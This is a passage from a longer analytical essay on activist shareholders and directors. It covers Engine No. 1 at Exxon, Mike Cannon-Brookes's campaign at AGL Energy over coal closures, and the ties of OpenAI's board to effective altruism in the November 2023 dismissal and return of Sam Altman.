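Oil prices were already rising in the autumn of 2021, and they rose further after Russia invaded Ukraine. Exxon's expensive reserves began to look like a good investment. Its rivals reached the same conclusion. Chevron agreed to buy the oil producer Hess, and Occidental agreed to buy CrownRock, although neither buyer had directors from Engine No. 1. These deals are the best available evidence of what Exxon would have done without the three directors, and they suggest that the market mattered much more than who sat on the board. Exxon's low-carbon budget also fits this explanation, since it both grew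 and shrank while Hietala and Karsner were directors. Exxon says the pace of that spending depends on government support and customers' willingness to pay.

Investor support for the Follow This proposal also fell, from 28 per cent in 2022 to 11 per cent a year later, when shareholders rejected every proposal on the ballot. Many of those who voted for Engine No. 1 had been worried about debt and poor returns. By the end of 2025, Exxon was reporting shareholder returns of 29 per cent a year over five years, higher than at any comparable oil company. Penner had recommended in 2021 that Exxon cut back on new oil and return cash to shareholders. The company was returning large amounts of cash, but it had not cut back on new oil to do so.

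The campaign had won by uniting shareholders who wanted different things, and high oil prices gave the larger group what it wanted. Engine No. 1, with 0.02 per cent of the shares, could not hold the rest together. It had less leverage over Exxon than the car workers' union had over Chrysler, or than the climate campaigner who became the largest shareholder of the Australian power company AGL had over that company. Once BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were satisfied, none of the three directors' remaining backers could credibly threaten another contest.

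## AGL Energy: a climate campaigner as the largest shareholder

In 2022 Mike Cannon-Brookes, a prominent climate campaigner and co-founder of the software company Atlassian, bought 11 per cent of AGL Energy, Australia's largest electricity producer and largest emitter of greenhouse gases. He used his shares to stop AGL from splitting in two. Later that year shareholders elected four directors he had nominated, but AGL had already promised to leave coal by 2035. This order of events makes it easier than usual to separate what the directors achieved from what pressure on the company had achieved before their election.

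### From a takeover bid to a stake

AGL produced about 8 per cent of Australia's emissions, according to EcoGeneration's *Grok Ventures acquires 11 per cent stake in AGL* (2022). The company's value had fallen by 75 per cent in five years, which Reuters' *Australian billionaire Cannon-Brookes settles 11.3% stake buy in AGL Energy* (2022) attributed to cheap solar and wind power and government pressure to cut prices.

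In mid-2021 the board proposed to separate the coal-fired power stations from the rest of the business. The existing company would keep the coal plants and be renamed Accel Energy, and its shareholders would receive one share in a new company, AGL Australia, for each share they held. The German companies E.ON and RWE had made similar splits, as Wood (2022) pointed out in *AGL chaos highlights the size of the energy reform task*, but investors showed little enthusiasm for this one.

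Before Cannon-Brookes bought any shares, many shareholders already wanted faster cuts in emissions. While AGL was planning the split, 55 per cent of votes backed a resolution for targets in line with the Paris Agreement, according to Energy News Bulletin's *AGL climate resolution receives 55% shareholder vote*. The resolution still failed because it depended on a change to the company's constitution that shareholders rejected.

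In February 2022 Cannon-Brookes and Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, offered to buy AGL for 8 billion Australian dollars (A$), then for A$9 billion. The board refused both offers, and the bidders gave up in March. Cannon-Brookes then built a stake through his family's investment firm, Grok Ventures, partly by converting derivatives arranged with the bank JP Morgan into shares. By 18 May he had 11.28 per cent of AGL. Renew Economy's *Skin in the game* reported that the stake had cost about A$650 million, nearly all of it in cash. Grok often pointed out that AGL's directors together owned less than 0.02 per cent.

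Cannon-Brookes wanted AGL to remain one company and close its last coal unit by 2035. He doubted that Accel could survive on its own. Graeme Hunt, AGL's chief executive, complained that Grok had no plan "beyond scuttling the demerger". This was a fair criticism of a would-be owner, but it mattered less in a vote on the split, because shareholders could oppose the board's plan for different reasons without agreeing on another one.

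### How 11 per cent can become a quarter

The split needed the approval of 75 per cent of the votes cast, so its opponents could block it with just over 25 per cent. Unvoted shares don't count, so Grok's share of the vote would have been its 11.28 per cent stake divided by the turnout. Grok could have blocked the split by itself if turnout had been below about 45 per cent.

AGL has about 673 million shares. At the 2024 annual meeting, holders cast roughly 359 million votes on the best-supported resolutions (AGL Energy, 2024), a turnout of 53 per cent. The table shows how much support Grok would have needed from other shareholders at that turnout and at others.

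| Turnout | Votes cast | Grok's share of the vote | Other shares needed to block the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 303 million | 25.1% | none |
| 53% | 359 million | 21.1% | 14 million (2.1% of the company) |
| 60% | 404 million | 18.8% | 25 million (3.7%) |
| 70% | 471 million | 16.1% | 42 million (6.2%) |
| 100% | 673 million | 11.3% | 92 million (13.7%) |

Turnout is usually higher for a bitter public fight than for a routine meeting, so 60 or 70 per cent is a reasonable guess. Grok would then have needed support from the holders of another 4 to 6 per cent of the company. There was also a small risk that, before the vote, JP Morgan would recall shares it had lent, which amounted to 1.21 per cent of AGL. But Morningstar's *AGL might have to sell assets cheap* reported that the campaign had already won over the fund manager Martin Currie and the pension fund HESTA.

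AGL withdrew the plan on 30 May, about two weeks before the vote (AGL Energy 2022). The board still believed that most shareholders supported the plan, but given the likely turnout and the opposition of Grok and a few others, it did not expect the plan to get the 75 per cent it needed.

A 2023 vote at AGL's Australian rival Origin Energy shows that this fear was realistic. A group led by Brookfield was trying to buy Origin, and the deal also needed 75 per cent of the votes cast. Murdoch and Jackson reported that about 67 per cent of the proxy votes were in favour and 31 per cent against. Origin's largest shareholder, a pension fund with about 17 per cent of the shares, opposed the deal. It could have blocked the bid alone at any turnout below 68 per cent.

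### The coal exit came before the directors

When AGL gave up the split, it announced that chairman Peter Botten, Hunt and two other directors would leave. The company had already spent about A$160 million on the plan. It began a strategy review and promised to consult Grok, among others.

Patricia McKenzie, already a director, replaced Botten on 19 September, and Damien Nicks became interim chief executive. Later that month AGL announced that it would close Loy Yang A, its brown coal power station in Victoria, by 2035 instead of 2045. It also planned to spend up to A$20 billion on renewable energy and backup capacity by 2036. Its other big coal plant, Bayswater in New South Wales, was still due to close by 2033. The plan gave Cannon-Brookes the 2035 exit from coal he wanted, although Slater reports in *AGL shareholders support new Cannon-Brookes' board* that he had earlier wanted AGL out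 of coal by 2030.

The board seats came to a vote only after that. Cannon-Brookes had planned to ask for two seats if he defeated the split, but he eventually nominated four people who, like Exxon's new directors, were not campaigners. Mark Twidell had worked for Tesla's energy business. Kerry Schott, a former investment banker, had chaired the Energy Security Board, which advised governments on redesigning the electricity market. Christine Holman was a director of the wholesaler Metcash, and John Pollaers was a professor.

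The board supported Twidell and opposed the others, arguing that their skills were "already present" on the board or not the ones it was looking for, according to Renew Economy's *Cannon-Brookes wins historic battle to green up AGL Energy's board*. This argument was weak because AGL was a large company with only five directors. Proxy advisers, which advise investors how to vote, backed all four candidates. All four won on 15 November, each with between 61 and 98 per cent of the vote, according to Mehra's *Billionaire secures AGL board overhaul*.

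Grok's own votes still mattered. If turnout was about the same as in 2024, Grok cast a fifth of all votes, and the least popular nominee won only about half of the other votes. Shareholders were also less ambitious than Cannon-Brookes about the climate. At the same meeting, about two thirds of votes supported AGL's plan to leave coal by 2035.

### What the seats added

The enlarged board's first job was to find a permanent chief executive. It chose an insider, Nicks, whom the previous board had made interim chief.

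Cannon-Brookes's nominees had promised in recorded statements to be independent of him and to work for all shareholders, according to BusinessLIVE's *Australia's AGL Energy is taught lesson by activist shareholder* (2022). Their legal duty required the same. In August 2023, after they had spent nine months on the board, he still called AGL "one of the most toxic companies on the planet" (quoted by Black, in *Cannon-Brookes slams 'toxic' AGL*).

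The clearest disagreement between Mike Cannon-Brookes and AGL's board came in October 2025, when AGL asked shareholders to approve a new climate plan. All four of his nominees were still directors. The plan raised AGL's 2030 target for new renewable and backup capacity from 5 to 6 gigawatts, set a target for batteries, and included AGL's first target for Scope 3 emissions, such as those from the gas its customers burn. But it left the coal closure dates unchanged. Grok, Cannon-Brookes's investment company, voted against it. Capital Brief's *AGL climate transition action plan opposed by 31% of shareholder votes* (2025) reported that Grok called the plan an "incremental improvement" that still fell short of the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees.

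The plan passed with 69.2 per cent of the vote. The head of the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, which campaigns through shareholder votes, said the opposition sent the board an "unambiguous signal". Most of the opposing votes came from one investor, Grok, which then owned 70 million shares. Only 89.5 million votes went against the plan, so if Grok voted all its shares against it, fewer than 9 per cent of the other votes opposed it.

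None of the four nominees is known to have criticised the plan in public. They may have won the higher targets in the boardroom, or they may have agreed with their colleagues that earlier closures would be too risky or too expensive. As with Exxon's new directors, there is little reason to call them captured. But having four directors on the board did not get Cannon-Brookes any further on the issue he cared about most.

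Mike Cannon-Brookes avoided a problem that Kathryn Fuller had as a director of Alcoa. Because he never joined AGL's board, he could attack the company in public and vote against its plans while his nominees worked with management. That probably helped protect the movement's credibility. Greenpeace and the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility welcomed the election of his nominees and kept demanding that AGL close its coal plants sooner.

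The backlash was mild too. McKenzie had warned that "the lights will go out" if the move to renewables went too fast, but she accepted the result and promised to work constructively with the new directors. A company has more reason to cooperate with directors whose sponsor can still block its next big transaction. Shareholders re-elected Pollaers and Twidell in 2025 with 93 and 99 per cent of the vote. Schott retired at the end of her term. AGL Energy's *Notice of 2026 Annual General Meeting* (2026) lists Holman for re-election on 1 October 2026.

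### Batteries, gas and more reliable coal plants

AGL has invested heavily in batteries. In the year to June 2026 it spent more than A$600 million on "firming" projects, which supply power when there is too little wind or sun, according to The Motley Fool's *AGL Energy posts solid FY26 result, lifts dividend, eyes growth in renewables* (2026). A 500-megawatt battery at Liddell in New South Wales began operating in July, and another of the same size is under construction at Tomago.

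The company is more cautious about owning wind and solar farms. AGL Energy's *FY26 Results Announcement* (2026) reports that AGL sold its 19.9 per cent stake in Tilt Renewables for A$750 million and signed 15-year contracts to buy power from two of Tilt's wind farms. AGL is looking for partners to help finance more than 2 gigawatts of its own projects. It has started building a 220-megawatt gas plant in Western Australia.

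Meanwhile, AGL is making its coal plants more reliable. AGL Energy's *FY26 Results Presentation* (2026) shows that Bayswater was available to run 86 per cent of the time, up 9.4 percentage points in a year. Output from AGL's coal and gas plants still fell by 4.7 per cent, which should have reduced emissions, but AGL attributes the lower output to mild weather and more supply from other producers. Closing the Liddell coal plant in April 2023 reduced emissions much more, but AGL had set that date before Cannon-Brookes bought his shares. The closures he fought for are still seven to nine years away.

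AGL lost A$1.26 billion in the year to June 2023, partly because closing Loy Yang A early cut the plant's book value by about A$700 million. It made a profit of A$756 million in the year to June 2026, including A$268 million from the sale of the Tilt stake. Underlying profit, which excludes such one-off items, was A$631 million, slightly lower than the year before.

### Would AGL have left coal anyway?

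Wood argued in 2022 that coal plants would become less profitable whoever owned them, and that government policy would largely decide when they closed. Most observers already expected AGL's plants to close earlier than scheduled. Nine days before AGL dropped the split, Australians elected a Labor government that wanted 82 per cent of electricity to come from renewables by 2030. AGL's board also mentioned changing policy and wholesale prices when it said it expected earlier closures.

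Origin's behaviour supports this explanation. It had no shareholder like Cannon-Brookes, yet in February 2022 it brought forward the closure of its only coal plant by seven years, to 2025. It later postponed the closure.

But policy and prices don't easily explain why AGL moved so far in a single step. That same February, AGL had brought Loy Yang A's closure forward by only three years, from 2048 to 2045. Seven months later, after Cannon-Brookes had defeated the board, it brought the closure forward another ten years, to 2035. Victoria's target of 95 per cent renewable electricity by 2035 fits the new date, but the state announced it in October 2022, a few weeks after AGL's decision. The shareholding probably led AGL to make its promise several years sooner, even if coal's decline would eventually have forced the company to make one.

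Governments have had more influence on what AGL has built since. The Tomago battery has a long-term revenue agreement under a New South Wales scheme, and a proposed wind farm at Hexham in Victoria has won a federal contract. The batteries AGL operates also earned A$57 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in the latest year, so a board without the campaigner's nominees would have had good reasons to invest in batteries.

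Higher electricity prices could still tempt AGL, like any owner, to keep its coal plants running past their closure dates. In August 2026 traders were paying about A$78 a megawatt-hour for New South Wales power to be delivered in the year to June 2027, and A$102 for the year to June 2030. AGL attributes the difference partly to planned coal plant closures and growing demand from data centres. *Doesn't make sense* (Hannam, 2026) reports that AGL's chief executive has at least ruled out building new coal plants.

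### A smaller stake

Cannon-Brookes still holds most of his shares. *Notice of change in substantial holder notice* (2026), filed by Galipea Partnership, the family entity that owns them, records sales of 5.8 million shares in April 2023 and 6.7 million on 24 August 2026. That left 63.3 million, or 9.41 per cent of AGL. He sold the latest batch at A$8.78 a share, slightly above the average of about A$8.57 he had paid, so apart from dividends the campaign has made him little money.

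In a letter attached to AGL Energy's *Substantial holder notice lodged by Galipea Partnership* (2026), Grok described the latest sale as normal portfolio management and said its view of AGL as an investment had not changed. Grok also has options linked to another 13 million shares. These limit its gains and losses on about a fifth of its holding but do not affect its votes. At a turnout of 53 per cent, Grok would still cast nearly 18 per cent of the vote.

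### Campaigns at many companies

Economists have compared large numbers of factories and power stations to look for the effect of investor campaigns on pollution. One of these campaigns sought proxy access, the right of shareholders to put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. New York City's comptroller asked 75 American companies for it in November 2014. Investors who had owned 3 per cent of the shares for three years would be able to nominate up to a quarter of the board. The comptroller chose 33 of the companies, in coal, oil, gas and electricity, because of climate change.

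*The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2021) compares plants owned by the companies targeted on environmental grounds with other plants, before and after the campaign. Toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions fell at the targeted companies, and the air became cleaner within a mile of their plants. The companies spent more on reducing pollution, and the researchers found no drop in production that could explain the improvement.

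However, the comptroller did not choose the companies at random. Large emitters were under pressure from regulators and customers as well as investors, and some may already have been planning to install cleaner equipment. A comparison with other plants accounts for this only if those plants were under similar pressure.

Akey and Appel (2020) reached a different conclusion about the method in *Environmental Externalities of Activism*, a study of hedge fund campaigns. They used official records of the chemicals that each plant released. Emissions fell by about 17 per cent at plants owned by companies that a hedge fund had targeted, but mainly because the plants produced less, not because they used cleaner processes. Hedge funds usually want higher returns, and closing or shrinking an unprofitable plant can raise them.

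The two results are compatible, since a pension fund asking about climate risk and a hedge fund asking for profits want different things from a company. The difference matters for the environment because a filter permanently lowers a plant's pollution, but if the plant produces less instead, a competitor may produce more and pollute just as much. AGL's coal closures will cut output, so their benefit to the climate depends on whether wind, solar and batteries replace the lost power or other coal and gas plants do.

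Selling a polluting plant may achieve even less. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that American companies under environmental pressure tended to sell polluting plants to buyers under less pressure, often ones they already did business with. Pollution did not fall after the sales, though the sellers' environmental ratings improved. This gives some support to Cannon-Brookes's objection to the split, which would have given AGL Australia a cleaner record without closing any coal units. The comparison is imperfect because Accel would have been a listed company, initially with the same shareholders, who could have kept up the pressure.

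Owning shares without campaigning also seems to do little. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2023) found that ethical investment funds picked companies that already polluted less and treated workers better. The companies did not improve when these funds put more money into them, and the funds rarely tried to change them through shareholder proposals.

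None of these studies isolates the effect of a director. The 17 per cent figure is an average across all the hedge fund campaigns, some of which ended with a board seat and others with a settlement or a sale. The New York campaign persuaded many companies to agree to proxy access, but shareholders have hardly ever used it to nominate anyone. If that campaign did reduce pollution, it did so without putting new directors on the boards.

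## OpenAI: directors with ties to effective altruism, 2017 to 2023

Shareholders of ExxonMobil and AGL could vote out the directors that campaigners had nominated, but OpenAI, which developed the chatbot ChatGPT, had no shareholders with that power. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission. In November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four had close ties to effective altruism. Within a week Altman had his job back, and three of the four had left the board.

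### A movement that worries about AI

Effective altruism took shape around 2010 among philosophers, students and donors who wanted to work out how money or a career could do the most good. Many began with global health, where a cheap mosquito net can save a child from malaria. Some came to think that preventing a global catastrophe might matter even more. They reasoned that if a disaster would kill eight billion people, lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points is worth as much as saving 800,000 lives for certain. Critics object that nobody can measure such small changes in risk.

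Advanced AI became one of the movement's main concerns. Its members fear that developers could lose control of systems more capable than people, or that someone could use such systems to do enormous harm. Open Philanthropy is the biggest funder of work on these dangers, according to Lovely's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* Much of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy* reports that the organization had directed more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025.

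Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. They wanted all of humanity to benefit from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Musk left the board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a business that could take investors' money and pay them limited returns, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it.

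The directors served a nonprofit's mission, so restraining the business could be part of their job. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, later told a jury that such a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

### Thirty million dollars and a seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years (Open Philanthropy 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal.

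In the announcement, Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, particularly the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, and less from how OpenAI used the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He would encourage research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and ask for serious analysis of the policy problems AI might cause.

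At its launch, OpenAI emphasised distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought keeping some breakthroughs secret might prove safer. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI but expected that some might arise. Its argument for the size of the grant, which proved a good forecast, was that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks.

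The announcement also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties could have made Karnofsky reluctant to criticise OpenAI's researchers. But they also gave him informed friends in the organisation who could talk to him without going through the chief executive, which few outside directors have.

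Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought the low price of the seat was a bad sign. Donors had pledged about $1 billion to OpenAI, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was only 3 per cent of its expected funds. He argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted the endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He feared that within a year or so, people deciding where to put their money would take it as a sign that OpenAI was good for safety.

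Readers replied that OpenAI had famous founders and little need of anyone's approval, and that pledged money is not the same as money received. The second point was a good one. Musk, the main early donor, gave $38 million in the first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial of his later lawsuit. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was not much less, so OpenAI may well have wanted the money itself. But that supports another of Hoffman's objections, that a substantial grant would speed the growth of an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous.

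Defenders of the grant answer that OpenAI would have existed without it and would have raised its next round of funding sooner, perhaps setting up the for-profit business earlier. That is plausible, though with less money OpenAI might have had fewer research successes to show investors.

Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Outsiders still cannot answer that question. People close to Karnofsky have said that he got OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. They have also said that the seat led to good changes, which they cannot describe because of confidentiality agreements. They may be right, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing what the changes were.

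### Two effective altruists, or four

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018. She later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" because OpenAI's structure seemed able to resist pressure from investors. Helen Toner, a think-tank researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined in 2021. Karnofsky stepped down the same year, after the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic, a rival AI company.

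Before the dismissal, OpenAI had said that none of its directors was an effective altruist. Afterwards, the news site Semafor wrote that three of the six had deep ties to effective altruism and that a fourth, Sutskever, held sympathetic views. Lovely thought both OpenAI and Semafor had miscounted. Toner and McCauley clearly had extensive ties, but Semafor's evidence for including Adam D'Angelo was that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and shared some worries about AI. Lovely searched the movement's main online forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo.

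Sutskever's worry about AI doesn't make him a member of the effective altruism movement. Alan Turing worried about AI too, as Lovely pointed out. The most defensible count of directors with ties to the movement is two.

| Director in November 2023 | Main occupation | Known ties to effective altruism | Signed the dismissal | After Altman's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | None | No | Chief executive again |
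| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | None | No | President again |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Similar worries about AI | Yes | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Weak | Yes | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur, scientist at RAND | Extensive | Yes | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Think-tank researcher | Extensive | Yes | Left the board |

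Toner and McCauley held a third of the seats. They could not dismiss anyone without D'Angelo and Sutskever.

### Testimony in a case about something else

Much of the evidence about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit about a different issue. In 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, claiming that they had betrayed a charity by turning it into a profit-making business. He asked for $150 billion in damages. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, the jury heard recorded testimony from several people involved in the events of 2023.

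On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, so no court has decided whether Altman misled the board. Musk said he would appeal.

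The witnesses spoke under oath, but most of them had something at stake. Altman was defending himself, and Toner and McCauley were defending their decision. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs a competing company. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025. These ties to OpenAI give some extra weight to what he said against Altman.

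### The complaints about Altman

Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he waited until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession.

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever discussed his concerns with the three outside directors. One of them, probably D'Angelo, asked for evidence. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman heard about the discussions, he would find a way to end them. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

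Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. She had given Altman a written list of complaints in September 2022, including that constant panic about projects and goals was causing "chaos and churn", according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Futurism reported that she also testified that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board.

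The outside directors also had complaints. Toner said they had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Field and Lopatto (2026), reporting from the courtroom in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, noted that Altman had not been fully open with the directors about his interest in an OpenAI investment fund. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the release of GPT-4 in India as another warning sign. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

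Relations got worse in October 2023, when Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her. Altman then told Sutskever that another director wanted Toner to resign, but that director said she had never said so. Altman's claim was a small matter compared with a missed safety review, but the directors could check it by talking to one another.

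### November 2023, day by day

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive.

The directors announced Altman's removal on Friday, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman learned in an eight-minute call that Altman had been removed and that he had lost his own board seat. Lopatto (2026) reported from Brockman's testimony that he was given no reason. He soon resigned as president. Neither man had been able to answer the accusations beforehand, and the directors had not consulted Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

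By Saturday several people were talking about leaving to start a new company. That day or the next, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic and putting its leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He also recalled that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and sounded excited but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has denied setting up the call and disputes that the other directors favoured a merger. She testified, however, that she thought it "an option worth considering" among several difficult ones.

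At a meeting after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the organisation would be destroyed if he did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that letting it happen could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who described the exchange, could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong that weekend.

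On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision. Murati was by then working to bring Altman back, and the two exchanged 78 text messages that night. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked whether things looked good or bad, and she answered, "Directionally very bad." The directors had given her their reasons why he could not be chief executive. They wanted someone new in place that night and chose Emmett Shear, a technology executive from outside the company.

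Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and every other OpenAI employee. On Monday morning, staff sent the board a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. More than 750 people, nearly the whole workforce, eventually signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed three days after he had helped to announce the dismissal.

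Late on Tuesday, 21 November, the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Two of the new directors, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, hired a law firm to investigate. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had traced the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

### Ideology or candour

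Some commentators blamed effective altruism. They argued that directors who feared AI had removed Altman because he was building it quickly, and had cared too little whether the company survived. Toner's remark about the mission fits this account, as does the idea of handing OpenAI to Anthropic, whose founders shared many of the movement's concerns. During Sutskever's deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI went through the family connections between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi".

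All of this evidence except the family ties dates from after the vote. The complaints that led up to the vote came largely from Sutskever and Murati, who did not belong to the movement. Toner testified that these complaints had materially advanced the board's own concerns. Murati called her own complaints "completely management related". D'Angelo, who probably asked for the memo, had only weak ties to effective altruism. Even Altman told the jury there had been "a breakdown of trust between me and the board", though he blamed misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive anyone.

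The directors' doubts about Altman's honesty explain the vote better than ideology does, but the two explanations overlap. A false statement about a safety review is worse if the review exists to prevent a catastrophe, and Toner and McCauley had joined the board partly because they thought a catastrophe was possible. McCauley also said the nonprofit structure could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. Directors who wanted to restrain the company had a greater need for an honest chief executive than ordinary directors did.

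The movement's beliefs probably mattered more after the staff rebelled. Most directors would give way if they thought the company would otherwise collapse. Toner was at least willing to consider that outcome, as a director of a nonprofit with OpenAI's mission arguably should be.

Sutskever's 52-page memo against Altman was less thorough than its length suggests. He had relied on Murati for most of it and had not spoken to the other people he named as possible witnesses. His claim that Altman had been pushed out of a previous job for similar behaviour was based on what Murati said another executive had told her. He didn't know whether the model in the safety-review complaint had gone through the review. He said afterwards that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But the directors knew at first hand, without his memo, what Altman had failed to tell them about the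 ChatGPT launch and the investment fund.

### Why a majority was not enough

According to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*, Altman later said the board had the legal power to dismiss him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure of its own. He added in court that, technically, the same board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

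Nobody overruled the directors. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three could have outvoted him and kept Shear. They gave in because almost everything that made OpenAI valuable was about to leave, and they had no legal means of stopping it.

Employees can resign, and many of them had a financial reason to want Altman back. Lovely points out that the dismissal had derailed a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she expected less attention to safety. Murati thought Altman had deceived her, but she testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology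 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. The 750 signatures are therefore better evidence that people feared for the company than that they believed Altman.

Microsoft made the threat to resign believable by offering to hire everyone. Hundreds of people seldom give up good jobs at the same time, since each risks being among the few who actually leave, and Nadella's offer removed most of that risk. He testified that he had worried about Altman and Brockman starting a competitor and wanted to "hang onto the band". Microsoft had also invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Nadella had told a journalist that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", meaning it had the computers, its own products and the software connections needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

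The union's director at Chrysler had influence because workers could stop production. OpenAI's workers used much the same threat against the directors who wanted restraint. Those directors had no support from a large investor, union or regulator.

The directors also made their position worse. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. Secrecy kept Altman from organising a defence, but it also left the directors without prepared allies, and they never gave employees or the public much evidence. Murati asked them for a fuller justification. Toner said Murati had waited to see which way the wind was blowing and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner was also frustrated that Murati would not tell her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the decision.

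Toner has a point, since the board had just appointed Murati chief executive and she used the position to help Altman. If Murati had explained her complaints to the staff on Friday, fewer of them might have signed the letter. But this seems unlikely to have been enough, given the lost share sale and Microsoft's offer. The board probably needed to secure Microsoft's consent, or at least find a replacement the staff trusted, before it acted.

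### What it cost the movement

Toner and McCauley, the two directors with ties to effective altruism, lost their seats on OpenAI's board. Critics had accused Leon Sullivan of capture at General Motors, but that charge would be hard to make against Toner and McCauley, who had voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive. The result, however, was a board on which the movement had less influence. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which prepared for AGI, and another that worked on keeping very capable AI under human control.

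The dismissal probably did not cause those closures. Campbell had watched OpenAI turn from research towards commercial products over several years, and the company might have closed the teams under the old board too, though that board would have been more likely to object.

The movement's reputation suffered as well. Semafor wrote that its followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". The criticism came a year after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's most prominent donors.

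Lovely thought the movement didn't deserve most of the blame. Sutskever and D'Angelo had both co-founded companies worth billions of dollars, and nobody had explained how two effective altruists could have made them incompetent. Lovely also found the comparison with FTX ironic. In 2018, some effective altruists at Bankman-Fried's trading firm tried to force him out for dishonesty, but they lacked the power to do so and resigned. At OpenAI, effective altruists had the power to remove a chief executive they distrusted, and the movement took the blame when they used it.

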